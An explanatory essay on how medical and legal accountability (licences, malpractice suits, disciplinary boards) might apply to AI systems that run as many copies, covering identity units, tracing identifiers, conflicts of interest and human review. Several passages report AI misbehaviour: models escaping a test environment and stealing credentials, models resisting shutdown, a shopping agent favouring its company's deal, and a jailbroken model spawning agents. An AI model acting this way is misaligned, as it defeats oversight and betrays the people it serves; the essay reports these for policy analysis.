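# Professional accountability for AI agents that can be copied

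## How professional accountability works when the practitioner is one person

Professional accountability is how a society decides who may do skilled and risky work, such as medicine or law, and makes those people answer for how they do it. Its main instruments are the licence, the malpractice suit and the disciplinary board. Legislatures and courts designed all three for human practitioners, each of whom has one name and one career and can take on a limited number of patients or clients. AI systems now do some of the same work, and a company can run thousands of copies of one system at once, all with the same strengths and faults. Whether the existing instruments can work for these systems depends on how they work for a single human practitioner, and American medicine has some of the fullest records of that.

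### From medical school to a licence

A doctor who wants to practise family medicine in Ohio must first earn an accredited degree, pass national examinations and work for some years under supervision. These requirements screen out people who lack the knowledge or cannot apply it, before any patient depends on them. The state medical board then grants her a licence, which permits her to do work that the law otherwise forbids. The board can later limit, suspend or revoke it.

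Every licence has a scope of practice, meaning the tasks, patients and degree of independence it permits. A US physician's scope is very wide, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants often need an agreement with a supervising doctor. Hospitals add their own limits. A hospital approves each clinician for particular procedures, reviews the results and can suspend the approval. So the Ohio doctor may be fully licensed but not allowed to deliver babies at the nearest hospital. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, lists these steps for human clinicians beside a proposed licence for AI.

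Medicine is a large profession, but each physician sees a limited number of people. The *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025) counted 1,082,187 actively licensed physicians, 27% more than in 2010. Using Virginia insurance claims, Britz, Funk and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Primary Care Capacity* that the median primary care physician saw 1,290 different patients in 2021. Physicians there averaged about 2,800 visits a year. Studies of actual visits and doctors' own reports suggest a panel (the patients for whom one doctor is responsible) of 1,200 to 1,900. Planners often cite 2,500, but that number began as a proposed goal and has no empirical basis. The average panel that family physicians reported fell from 2,362 in 2013 to 1,760 in 2021, according to Bazemore, Morgan and Grumbach (2024) in *Self-Reported Panel Size Among Family Physicians Declined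 by Over 25%*.

### A lawsuit and a complaint

Suppose some years later the Ohio doctor twice puts off a biopsy, and the patient's cancer spreads. The patient can sue her for malpractice, which is professional negligence that harms a patient or client. To win, the patient must prove that the doctor fell short of the standard of care, the level of skill and caution a court expects of a competent doctor in her position, and that this lapse caused the harm. The suit is meant to compensate the patient, and the threat of being sued should make other doctors more careful.

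But her insurer will usually pay. Malpractice insurance ensures there is money for the patient, but it also weakens the deterrent. Becker's ASC's *Malpractice costs in 2026* summarises a survey of physicians' premiums for 2024, in which 29% put theirs between $10,000 and $19,999, the most common band, and 30% did not know what they paid. A premium that a doctor does not know is unlikely to change how she practises. The ordeal of the suit and the record it leaves probably influence her more.

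The patient can also complain to the state medical board, as can a colleague, a hospital or another state's board. In a Medscape survey reported by Becker's ASC in *25% of physicians have faced a medical board investigation at least once*, nearly one in four physicians had faced a board investigation. Patients and their families prompted about 34% of investigations, and other physicians prompted 24%. According to *About Physician Discipline*, by the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the board investigates, holds a hearing and, if it finds that the doctor broke the state's Medical Practice Act, issues an order. The doctor has a right to due process throughout, but the board can suspend a licence at once when patients face immediate harm.

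The board's order may impose a fine, a reprimand, further education, supervised probation, a restriction such as the loss of prescribing rights, a suspension or a revocation. The board uses courses and probation to retrain doctors it thinks can safely keep practicing, and revocation to remove those it considers dangerous. These sanctions do not compensate the patient, but a board can act before anyone is injured, because drug abuse, fraud and poor record-keeping are also grounds for discipline.

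One case in the North Carolina Medical Board's *NCMB Adverse Actions Report* (2026) includes several of these steps. Two employees reported that a doctor smelled of alcohol and had trouble starting an intravenous line on a child. The doctor surrendered the licence in May 2025, was diagnosed with alcohol use disorder and completed inpatient and outpatient treatment. The state's physician health programme now supports an application for a new licence, under a five-year monitoring contract. The treatment and monitoring apply to the same person whose conduct was reported.

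### Warning the next hospital

A doctor who loses a licence in one state might move to another and practise there. Congress passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act in 1986 partly to stop this. The act led to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a confidential federal register of malpractice payments and adverse actions by licensing boards, hospitals and other bodies (National Practitioner Data Bank, *Data Analysis Tool*, 2026). Hospitals must consult it before they appoint a doctor, and must check their whole medical staff at least every two years (Oshel and Steinbrook, *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen). The public cannot look up individual doctors in it. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) runs a separate service that alerts a doctor's other licensing boards within 24 hours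 of a disciplinary action.

According to *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit*, a malpractice payment enters the Data Bank only if an organisation makes it on behalf of an individual, to settle a written complaint that concerns care and demands money. A settlement made on behalf of the hospital alone is therefore not recorded against the doctor. *The Practice of Cranial Neurosurgery and the Malpractice Liability Environment* warns that the Data Bank undercounts malpractice payments for this reason.

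### How often the system acts

Medical boards rarely take a doctor out of practice. Oshel and Steinbrook counted 1,196 serious actions in 2023, down from 1,493 in 2019. Their count includes revocations, suspensions, restrictions and surrenders during an investigation, but not probation, because they regard most probation conditions as unenforceable. From 2021 to 2023, the average was 0.81 serious actions a year per 1,000 licensed physicians.

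Lawsuits are more common. In a 2024 national survey by the American Medical Association, 1.8% of physicians reported being sued in the previous year and 28.7% at least once in their career (Hardiman, 2026, *Medical liability claim frequency among U.S. physicians*). Of the claims that closed between 2016 and 2018, 65% were withdrawn or dismissed, and physicians won 89% of the few that reached a verdict.

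*Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims* (Hyman, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) counted 39,691 paid claims against physicians from 2014 to 2018, or just under 8,000 a year. In 2024, there were 11,388 payments across a wider group that also includes nurses, dentists and other practitioners, according to a law firm's analysis in Becker's ASC's *Malpractice payouts soaring as cases fall 20%*. Those payments totaled $4.93 billion, or about $433,000 each.

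*Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* found that about 1% of all physicians accounted for 32% of the 66,426 malpractice claims paid from 2005 to 2014. That 1% includes everyone who had two or more paid claims in the decade. Bad luck or a risky specialty would put some doctors in that group.

Hyman and colleagues tested whether bad luck could explain repeat claims by randomly assigning claims to physicians at each state's usual rate in 10,000 simulations. On average, 963 simulated physicians had two paid claims in five years and 16 had three or more. The real numbers were 3,246 and 883. Of physicians with no paid claims from 2009 to 2013, 3.3% had one in the next five years, compared with 12.4% of those with one earlier claim and 37% of those with three or more. In Illinois, where the researchers could separate specialties, earlier claims predicted later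 ones in both high-risk and lower-risk fields. A hospital can therefore learn something useful about a person it is about to hire from a register of past claims. The register is limited as a filter, though, because 68% of payments in the ten-year study concerned doctors who had only one.

### Where the human system falls short

Most medical harm never reaches a court or a board. Oshel and Steinbrook cite a federal study of Medicare patients, most of them over 65, who were in hospital in October 2008. It found that 13.5% suffered an adverse event, or about 134,000 people nationally in that month, and reviewers judged 44% of the events preventable. Even allowing for the different years and for harms too slight to sue over, the 11,388 malpractice payments made in all of 2024 are very few compared with roughly 59,000 preventable events in a single month. Payment is also an imperfect sign of fault.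 The FSMB points out that insurers sometimes settle because of the terms of a policy, regardless of the claim's merits and without asking the doctor.

Medical boards discipline doctors at very different rates. Ohio's board took serious action at almost 11 times the rate of neighbouring Indiana's, and Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think that Ohio's doctors are 11 times worse. According to the Oregon Medical Board's *Analyzing Board Actions for Consistency* (2026), state auditors warned in January 2024 that the board risked making inequitable decisions and urged it to adopt sanctioning guidelines.

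Even the counts of serious actions are unreliable. Oshel and Steinbrook found none by Pennsylvania's main medical board in the Data Bank's file for 2023, and called the trend alarming. But the Pennsylvania Department of State lists five revocations and 17 suspensions by that board in the same year, so at least part of the collapse came from actions not reaching the Data Bank.

Licensing boards are also slow. The Pennsylvania board opened 20,010 cases from 2021 to 2025 and closed 18,447, so its backlog grew. The action North Carolina took in March 2026 against a doctor with a Dallas address stemmed from an order North Dakota's board had issued in October 2023. A fair comparison would judge accountability for AI against this system as it actually works, including its delays and blind spots.

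### Five assumptions

Professional accountability works as well as it does because five things are usually true of human practitioners. Nobody had to write them into the law, because until recently every practitioner was human.

The licence, the lawsuit, the probation order and the Data Bank report all attach to one person, who will still be the same person ten years later in another state. Past claims against a doctor would be useless as a warning if the doctor could become a different person and keep the same name.

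One practitioner can see only a limited number of patients. At 2,800 visits a year, a primary care physician needs about 36 years to reach 100,000 visits. Some employers set the limit by rule. The Veterans Health Administration, for example, assigns 1,200 patients to each full-time primary care clinician, according to *A Novel Primary Care Planning Informatics Tool Informed by Data-Driven Multimorbidity Grouping*. Even a doctor with very bad habits can harm patients only as fast as one person can see them, so a medical board that takes two years to act can still prevent much of the harm.

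Different practitioners' errors are largely independent. If one doctor misreads a scan, another may well read it correctly, which is why a second opinion is worth having. Insurance also depends on this independence. About 96% of physicians had no paid claim in the five years that Hyman and colleagues used as their starting period, so their premiums could cover the losses of the others. The errors are only roughly independent because doctors share textbooks and guidelines, and a bad guideline can mislead a whole specialty.

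The assumption that the person fears loss and learns from sanctions has the weakest support. A licence represents a decade of training and a livelihood, so the prospect of losing it probably has some effect. But Hyman and colleagues found that doctors with a paid claim were no less likely to have another in the 19 states that publish such claims than in the states that do not, so publicity alone seems to add little. We also cannot tell from the claims data how the same doctors would have fared if they had not been sued.

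Removing one practitioner leaves most of the service intact. When a board revokes a family physician's licence, somewhat more than a thousand patients need a new doctor. That can be a real hardship in a state like Virginia, which Britz and colleagues estimated was already short 1,305 primary care physicians. But the state's other doctors keep working, so the board can decide the case without worrying that its decision will endanger the health system.

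The idea of a practitioner who works alone is already a little out of date. Humayun Chaudhry, the FSMB's chief executive, notes in *Advancing Medical Regulation* that 74% of US physicians are now employees. Hospitals choose their equipment, set their schedules, and can share legal responsibility for what they do. Even so, each physician still holds an individual licence.

### The same job done by software

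Now suppose that a company, the developer, trains an AI model to advise patients. The model is the trained system, defined by its weights, which are the numbers that training fixes. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model exactly. A hospital group, the deployer, sets the model up to answer messages that patients send at night. It gives the model written instructions, access to medical records and a rule that any mention of chest pain goes to a nurse. This set-up is a deployment. If another hospital group gave the same model different instructions, that would be a different deployment.

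When 400 patients write at the same time, 400 instances run at once, each a running copy of the model with its own conversation. In the spring the developer retrains the model and releases a new version under the same product name, which may answer the same message differently. The system would become an AI agent if the hospital group let it plan and act towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction, for example by booking tests and chasing up the results.

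Suppose one of those 400 answers leads a patient to put off a biopsy. The instance that produced it may stop running when the conversation ends, while other instances with the same weights keep answering everyone else.

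## Which AI counts as the practitioner: model, version, deployment or instance

A patient who complains to a medical board about a doctor names the doctor on the form. A patient whose biopsy was postponed because of a hospital group's night-time AI system could name the model, the version, the deployment or the instance. That choice determines how many other patients a finding of fault concerns and who has to make changes afterwards.

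### Four candidates

The weights are the most exact candidate. Anyone who holds a copy can check it against the original by computing a hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one number in the file does. But weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and the same file can answer patients in a hospital and draft advertisements in an office. If the developer has published the weights, strangers can run copies without the developer's knowledge. The exactness also makes a ruling easier to evade, because a developer who slightly changes a few of the numbers has a new file with a new hash and, quite possibly, the same fault.

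Within a version, everything the developer had trained, tested and described by the release date stays the same. The evidence for this is the developer's release log and the system card, a document that describes what a system can do and how it performed in tests. The quality of that evidence depends on the developer's record-keeping. Chan, Kolt and colleagues noted in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated the system card since the initial release. A version also excludes anything a hospital adds to it.

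The deployment includes those additions. Of the candidates, it looks the most like a doctor in a post, since it has a workplace, a set of tasks and something like an employer. The deployer's configuration files and contracts show what it consisted of on a given day. But its boundaries are not fixed. The hospital group can rewrite an instruction in a minute, the developer can replace the underlying version without the hospital doing anything, and a single deployment may send easy questions to one model and hard ones to another.

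The instance is what the patient dealt with. Chan and colleagues treat it as roughly one chat session, consisting of a user and a history of interaction, and they count even a regenerated answer as a new instance. The conversation log identifies it. Instances with the same weights can behave differently, for example because a user gave one unusual instructions or an attacker hijacked it, so an investigator needs to be able to tell them apart. A register of past claims can warn a hospital about a doctor it is about to hire, but a register of instances would not protect later patients in this way, because an instance advises no one after its conversation ends.

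### One wrong prescription

Patients with rheumatoid arthritis normally take the drug methotrexate once a week. Taking the same dose every day can be fatal. Suppose an AI system renews a patient's prescription and writes "daily".

The fault may lie in training. If the developer's data taught the model to group methotrexate with drugs taken every day, any instance in any hospital can repeat the error. The hospital group could add a warning to its instructions to the model, but that would protect only its own patients. Somebody has to correct the version and check other versions that came from the same training. Downloaded copies of the weights will keep the fault whatever the developer does.

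The fault could instead be in the hospital group's instructions, which tell the system to move long-term medicines to once-a-day dosing because patients find that easier to remember. The same version correctly writes "weekly" at other hospitals. If a regulator suspended the version, those hospitals would lose a sound product, and the bad instruction would still apply to whichever model the group bought next.

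Finally, suppose that a faulty data transfer has corrupted one patient's record so that it shows a year of daily methotrexate, and the instance renews that prescription. The error endangers no other patient. Only the log of that instance, with a copy of the record as it stood at the time, can show what happened. But the corrupted record may not be the only fault, because a competent pharmacist would query daily methotrexate for arthritis whatever the record showed. Perhaps the deployment should have included a dose check, or a better version would have caught the problem without one.

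All of these faults produce the same document. To tell them apart, an investigator can rerun the case and change one factor at a time, removing the hospital's instructions in one set of runs and correcting the record in another. A model's answers can vary from run to run, so a single rerun proves little, and she would want to measure the error rate over many. She also needs the old version of the model, and the instructions and record from that day. A board that licensed AI systems would have to require someone to preserve all of these.

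The best unit for a licence is therefore a named version in a named deployment, since the prescription depends on both. The licensing authority would then have to decide which changes to the version or deployment require a new review. The instance works better as a unit of evidence. Chan and colleagues allow for this by letting incident records cover anything from a single instance to every version of a system. One example is a record of all incidents involving hospitals and the GPT-4 version of 9 April 2024.

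### Thin and thick identity

Whatever unit a regulator picks has to connect to somebody who can pay, explain or put things right. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls this connection thin identity, which ties each action of an AI system to a person or organisation that the law can hold responsible. The more ambitious thick identity identifies an AI agent as a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals, so that the law could sanction the agent itself.

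Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an agent based on Claude, Anthropic's model, speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and works with a group of small open-weight Qwen agents that examine the router and nearby networks. Amazon's Alexa helps to coordinate. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the house has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. The homeowner asks Claude to investigate. The Qwen agents stopped running months ago, and one of the routes was authorised by something that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody claims. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains, since the original Claude agent and its copies could be counted as one agent or eighteen.

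Thin identity requires only a way to trace each action back to whoever initiated it, not a decision about which AI counts as the practitioner. Licensing cannot work without this. A patient who wants advice from a licensed provider has to be able to check that this particular conversation comes from one, and a regulator who finds an unlicensed system issuing prescriptions has to be able to find the company behind it. Arbel and colleagues compare this with the rules that require banks to identify their customers.

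But the people behind a harmful action have good reason to hide. In a darker version of the story, one user tricks a GPT model into breaking its rules, and the model starts fifteen Qwen agents, which then set a trap for an innocent Claude. Fraudsters have long hidden behind shell companies and stolen identities, and a new AI instance is far easier to get than either. Even careful users would rather their agents were hard to trace, because anyone who runs an agent risks liability for what it does.

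Some of the concealment may come from the systems themselves. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped a test environment, stole credentials and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The use of stolen credentials can lead an investigator to attribute an action to the wrong party.

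Thick identity is even harder to establish because it depends on goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a world that blames Anna whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to everything, and the law has to punish both. By the same reasoning, nobody can tell whether 400 instances are one offender or 400 without knowing whether they share goals. Anthropic trains Claude to have certain values, but it is unclear whether "Claude" here means the model, each deployment or each conversation.

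There is little evidence on whether AI models care what happens to their copies. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some do from an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which some models resisted shutdown more often after a message saying that the computer held their only copy. The inference is shaky, because the message also said the models would never run again, and the dramatic wording may have been enough to change the result. A medical board would need to settle the question only if it wanted to punish the agent itself rather than discipline a company. To make such punishment possible, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that people would own and AI agents would run.

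### Tracing an action

Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent logging in to a hospital portal currently uses the credentials its user gave it. The agent looks like the patient to the hospital, and no record links a harmful action to the company responsible.

Chan and colleagues would start with a two-part identifier, with one part shared by every instance of a system and the other unique to a single instance. The shared part changes when the underlying model changes. If a customer fine-tunes a system (trains it further on the customer's own data), that system gets a new shared part with a link to the original. In the methotrexate case, a regulator would also want the shared part to change when the hospital group rewrites its instructions to the system.

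The identifier then leads to the system card, a database of past incidents, and the identifiers of any instance that created this one or that it created. The links between instances help when agents start other agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent sets up several more to make scam phone calls, possibly through different AI companies. Each new agent gives the telephone company its identifier, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might already be able to do this by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly.

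An identifier alone proves little, as build 3847.20b shows. Encrypted connections already guard against someone altering an identifier on its way to the hospital. To prevent someone from forging an identifier in its name, the deployer adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. To stop someone from attaching a genuine identifier to a different agent, the deployer can bind the identifier to each output. The signature shows who made a record and that nobody has changed it since, but a deployer can still sign a log that names the wrong version.

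The signed record therefore has to match two dated logs, one in which the developer records every version with the hash of its weights and one in which the deployer records its instructions to the system. An investigator who knows when the system wrote the prescription can then work out which version was running and under which instructions.

Outsiders also need a place to look up the identifier. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype public registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific work. Each record gives the agent's name and type, its base model and version, its human operator, and the papers or datasets it worked on. A medical registry would also have to record the deployment. US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would require companies that provide agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission. It would also direct the National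 Institute of Standards and Technology to write identity standards, but Genasci Smith and colleagues object that nothing in the draft requires registered companies to adopt them.

Genasci Smith and colleagues prefer short-lived credentials that cover one task and can be revoked immediately. This is good security, but a licensing board also needs a history, so each credential would have to point to something that lasts.

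Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids most of this, because there is no deployer to issue the identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and other services could restrict agents without one. A user can also break the family links by pasting the text of one conversation into another. Chan and colleagues also advise against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence, because forged identifiers could lead to accusations against innocent people. In medicine, a log complete enough to rerun a case is also a copy of the patient's private conversation, which the hospital has to protect for as long as it keeps the log.

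### When several companies' agents share a task

In a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan considers an agent from company X that hands work to an agent from company Y, which calls on another from company Z. Suppose X's agent is renewing the methotrexate prescription. It asks Y's agent to summarise the patient's record, and Y's agent asks Z's to put the doses into a standard format. X's agent then writes "daily" on the prescription instead of "weekly". Z's agent may have converted the dose wrongly, Y's may have left out the word "weekly", or X's may have misread a correct summary.

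If nobody recorded what passed at each handoff, the investigator has only the patient's initial record and the final prescription. She cannot rerun the case one ingredient at a time, because she does not have the ingredients. She may not even know that Z was involved, since Y's agent chose its helper during the task and no human approved the combination. Srinivasan points out that a court would then have no evidence for dividing the fault among the companies. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not settle which of the three companies is responsible.

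Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log at every handoff that shows which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Much of the technology for this already exists. The OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for tracing what agents do, and agents from different companies can connect through shared protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. But the industry built these protocols to help agents work together, and according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, authorisation is still optional in the Model Context Protocol. A hospital could demand full logs in its contracts without waiting for a law, at least from the companies it deals with directly.

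### The same model on both sides of a dispute

Lawyers' rules on conflicts of interest are a good test of the four units. A lawyer may not act for both sides in a lawsuit, but opposing lawyers may consult the same textbook. If one lawyer in a firm has a conflict, the rest of the firm generally has it too, although the firm can sometimes screen that lawyer from the case and its files.

Suppose a tenant and a landlord in a dispute take advice from separate instances of one model. If the model's weights are the practitioner, a single lawyer is advising both sides. If the deployment is the practitioner, the two may be clients of one firm or of different firms, depending on who set up the service. If each instance is a practitioner, each side has its own lawyer, and the rules have always allowed opposing lawyers to have identical educations.

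A human lawyer who has heard a tenant's secrets still knows them when advising the landlord. An AI instance advising the landlord has no access to the tenant's conversation with another instance unless someone has built a route for the information. For example, the developer may train later versions on what users type, or another company may receive the text because the system runs on its software. In *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), an ethics opinion on the chatbots that law firms use with potential clients, the Oregon State Bar tells lawyers to find out about such routes. It suggests precautions such as keeping client information out of training and isolating each client's information from the others'. Adams (2024) reports that the New York City Bar likewise expects firms to ensure that a generative AI system has any ethical screens it needs.

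With those barriers in place, the textbook is a fair comparison for confidentiality, but it fails once instances share a memory. If the tenant admits on Monday to missing two rent payments, and the landlord's instance can use that on Tuesday, the deployment is like a firm without a screen. The Oregon State Bar already attributes some of a chatbot's knowledge to the lawyer who uses it. It says that when a potential client has told the chatbot enough, the lawyer should promptly enter that person in the firm's conflict system, because the information can bar the lawyer from acting for the other side. Hagy, writing on JD Supra, says the duty not to hire an expert who also works for the opponent arguably extends to some data-analysis services, since they base their advice on the data they take in. Confidentiality therefore depends on who shares the memory, and shared weights are harmless unless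 someone has trained them on a client's secrets.

None of these opinions decides whether one model may advise both sides through properly separated instances, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. The Oregon State Bar says there has been little analysis of the ethics of these tools. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) observes that the opinion has lawyers supervise the company that provides the service and does not treat the AI agent as an assistant, which leaves open what the agent is.

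Separate memories do not guarantee loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but chooses one at $450 because its company has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did that would breach the duty of loyalty. A legal-advice company with large landlords among its customers could similarly bias its advice to every tenant, even if no confidential information passed between conversations. Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty of loyalty on developers and deployers, since software has no legal personhood or assets to pay a judgment.

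Two instances of one model might also fail both clients by missing the same problem, such as a void clause in the lease, which two independent advisers would have had two chances to spot. Either side could also ask its own instance what it would advise the opponent, and get a fairly good guess at the advice the opponent is receiving.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the closest thing to a trial of this arrangement. Separate Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In the market whose deals people carried out, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants rated the fairness of deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where each end meant unfair to one of the parties. Copies of one model can apparently bargain for different people without obvious favouritism, although these people were colleagues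 with little reason to fight over things like ping-pong balls.

In parallel markets, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers using Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Participants rated Haiku's deals as just as fair as Opus's. Requiring opposing clients to use different models would keep them from sharing an adviser, but one client could end up with the weaker model and never find out.

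## A licensed human who answers for the AI's work

Hospitals and law firms usually avoid having to decide which AI is the practitioner by keeping a human in that role. The AI drafts a diagnosis, letter or contract, and a licensed person reviews the draft and takes professional responsibility for it as if it were her own work. An engineer who seals a design made with software does much the same. In the hospital group that answers patients' messages at night, a doctor would have to read and approve all 400 drafts before they were sent.

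Some states now require a licensed human to answer for the AI's work. Illinois lets therapists use AI only if they review and approve any therapeutic output (Kansas BSRB, *Examples of State Regulation on Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Maine's law of April 2026 is stricter and bars mental health professionals from using AI to make treatment decisions at all (summarised by the law firm Holland & Knight, 2026). In Utah, where the company Doctronic is testing AI that helps renew prescriptions, a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in November 2026 (Tanner, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, 2026).

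### The case for a human signature

The main advantage is that the existing ways of holding professionals accountable keep working. An injured patient can sue the doctor who approved the AI's answer, and the medical board can question or discipline that doctor. No legislature has to decide whether a version or a deployment of the AI counts as the practitioner, or how to punish one.

Requiring a signature also slows the system down. An AI that could answer a million patients a day can send only as many answers as its reviewers can read, which restores the caseload limit that professional accountability has always relied on.

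Developers also have reason to favor this arrangement, because it can protect them from liability. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

Doctors want to keep this role but are less willing to accept the liability. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework in August 2026 that insists doctors remain central to patient care. In November, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It wants to hold developers and vendors responsible, along with hospitals that require a particular product. If legislatures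 agreed, a doctor would still sign off on the AI's work, but an injured patient would often have to sue the developer, vendor or hospital instead.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

A signature makes patients safer only if the person who signs notices mistakes. Reviewers sometimes catch them. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians worked from AI drafts, one of which included a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. All but the least experienced physician removed the error.

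The study closest to the night-time message service is less encouraging. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, three of the errors were a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth draft attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug, and 15 of the 20 physicians missed the error. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, and 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI.

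Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer each question themselves before they saw an AI's answer and its sources. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time, but this depended heavily on how they judged the sources. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the AI's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The numbers are small, but the gap is wide, and these physicians had looked at the evidence, as a careful reviewer is supposed to do.

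Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment was harsher than ordinary practice, since the researchers first built trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Training doesn't fully protect doctors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound ones.

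*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the trial with the best result for reviewers. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. Pathologists are used to making their own diagnosis from a slide, while a busy doctor given a fluent draft may check little more than its tone. This could explain much of the difference from Biro's study.

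Biro and colleagues suspect that seeing many sound drafts made their physicians less alert. If so, reviewers will become less alert as AI improves, although they will also have fewer errors to catch. It is also unclear whether a doctor adds accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials in which physicians with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. Where that is true, the doctor's signature gives the patient someone to sue but does not improve the answer.

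### A million outputs a day

Suppose the hospital group's service grows to a million answers a day and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. That makes 50,000 hours of review a day. If reviewers work eight-hour days, the service needs 6,250 of them at work every day of the year, and at least 8,750 on the payroll if each has two days off a week.

Three minutes may be too low an estimate. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, which would raise the total to 9,375 working days. A draft also doesn't always save the doctor time. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations with patients found that AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

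Even at three minutes each, one reviewer would approve 160 answers a day and be professionally responsible for every one. By her eighteenth working day, she would have approved more than 2,800, the average number of visits a primary care physician in Virginia has in a year.

Human review is also hard for a low-priced service to afford. Doctronic charges patients $4 for a prescription renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If a reviewer costs $80 an hour, three minutes of her time uses up the whole fee.

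Deployers therefore have good reason to review less. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a serious error, and reviewers catch a third of the faulty answers they read, as the physicians in Biro's study did. Suppose also that software can flag the riskiest 2% of answers, and that these include half of the faulty answers.

| What reviewers read before it is sent | Working days of review per day | Faulty answers they read | Faulty answers they stop | Faulty answers that reach patients |
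|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 6,250 | 1,000 | 333 | 667 |
| A random 10% | 625 | 100 | 33 | 967 |
| The flagged 2% | 125 | 500 | 167 | 833 |

A random sample protects very few patients directly, but reviewers who find 33 faulty answers in a day can estimate how common the fault is, and the hospital or developer can then correct it for everyone. Under Doctronic's pilot plan, a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and later a random sample of about 10%.

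Flags stop more errors with much less work, but only if they pick out the answers that need checking. A rule that sends every mention of chest pain to a nurse will miss a patient who writes about a tight feeling down one arm. If the model is asked to flag its own doubtful answers, the fault that produces an error can also hide it. A version that has learned to treat methotrexate as a daily drug will probably not flag "daily" as unusual, but separate dose-checking software would.

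### What Utah would count as review

A draft bill in Utah would rule out most of these economies. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted it on 24 November 2026, after working on it with Representative Dave Shallenberger, and is asking for comments before the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) sets out its terms. For a review to be "meaningful", a licensed provider must judge "the specific output for the specific individual", with the power to change or reject it, before the patient receives anything. Five practices do not count:

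- reviewing only a sample of the outputs
- reviewing an output that the patient has already received
- confirming merely that the software worked or that nobody left a form unfinished
- sending each output automatically if the clinician does not step in
- relying on a reviewer whose workload, time or information does not allow a proper judgement of each output

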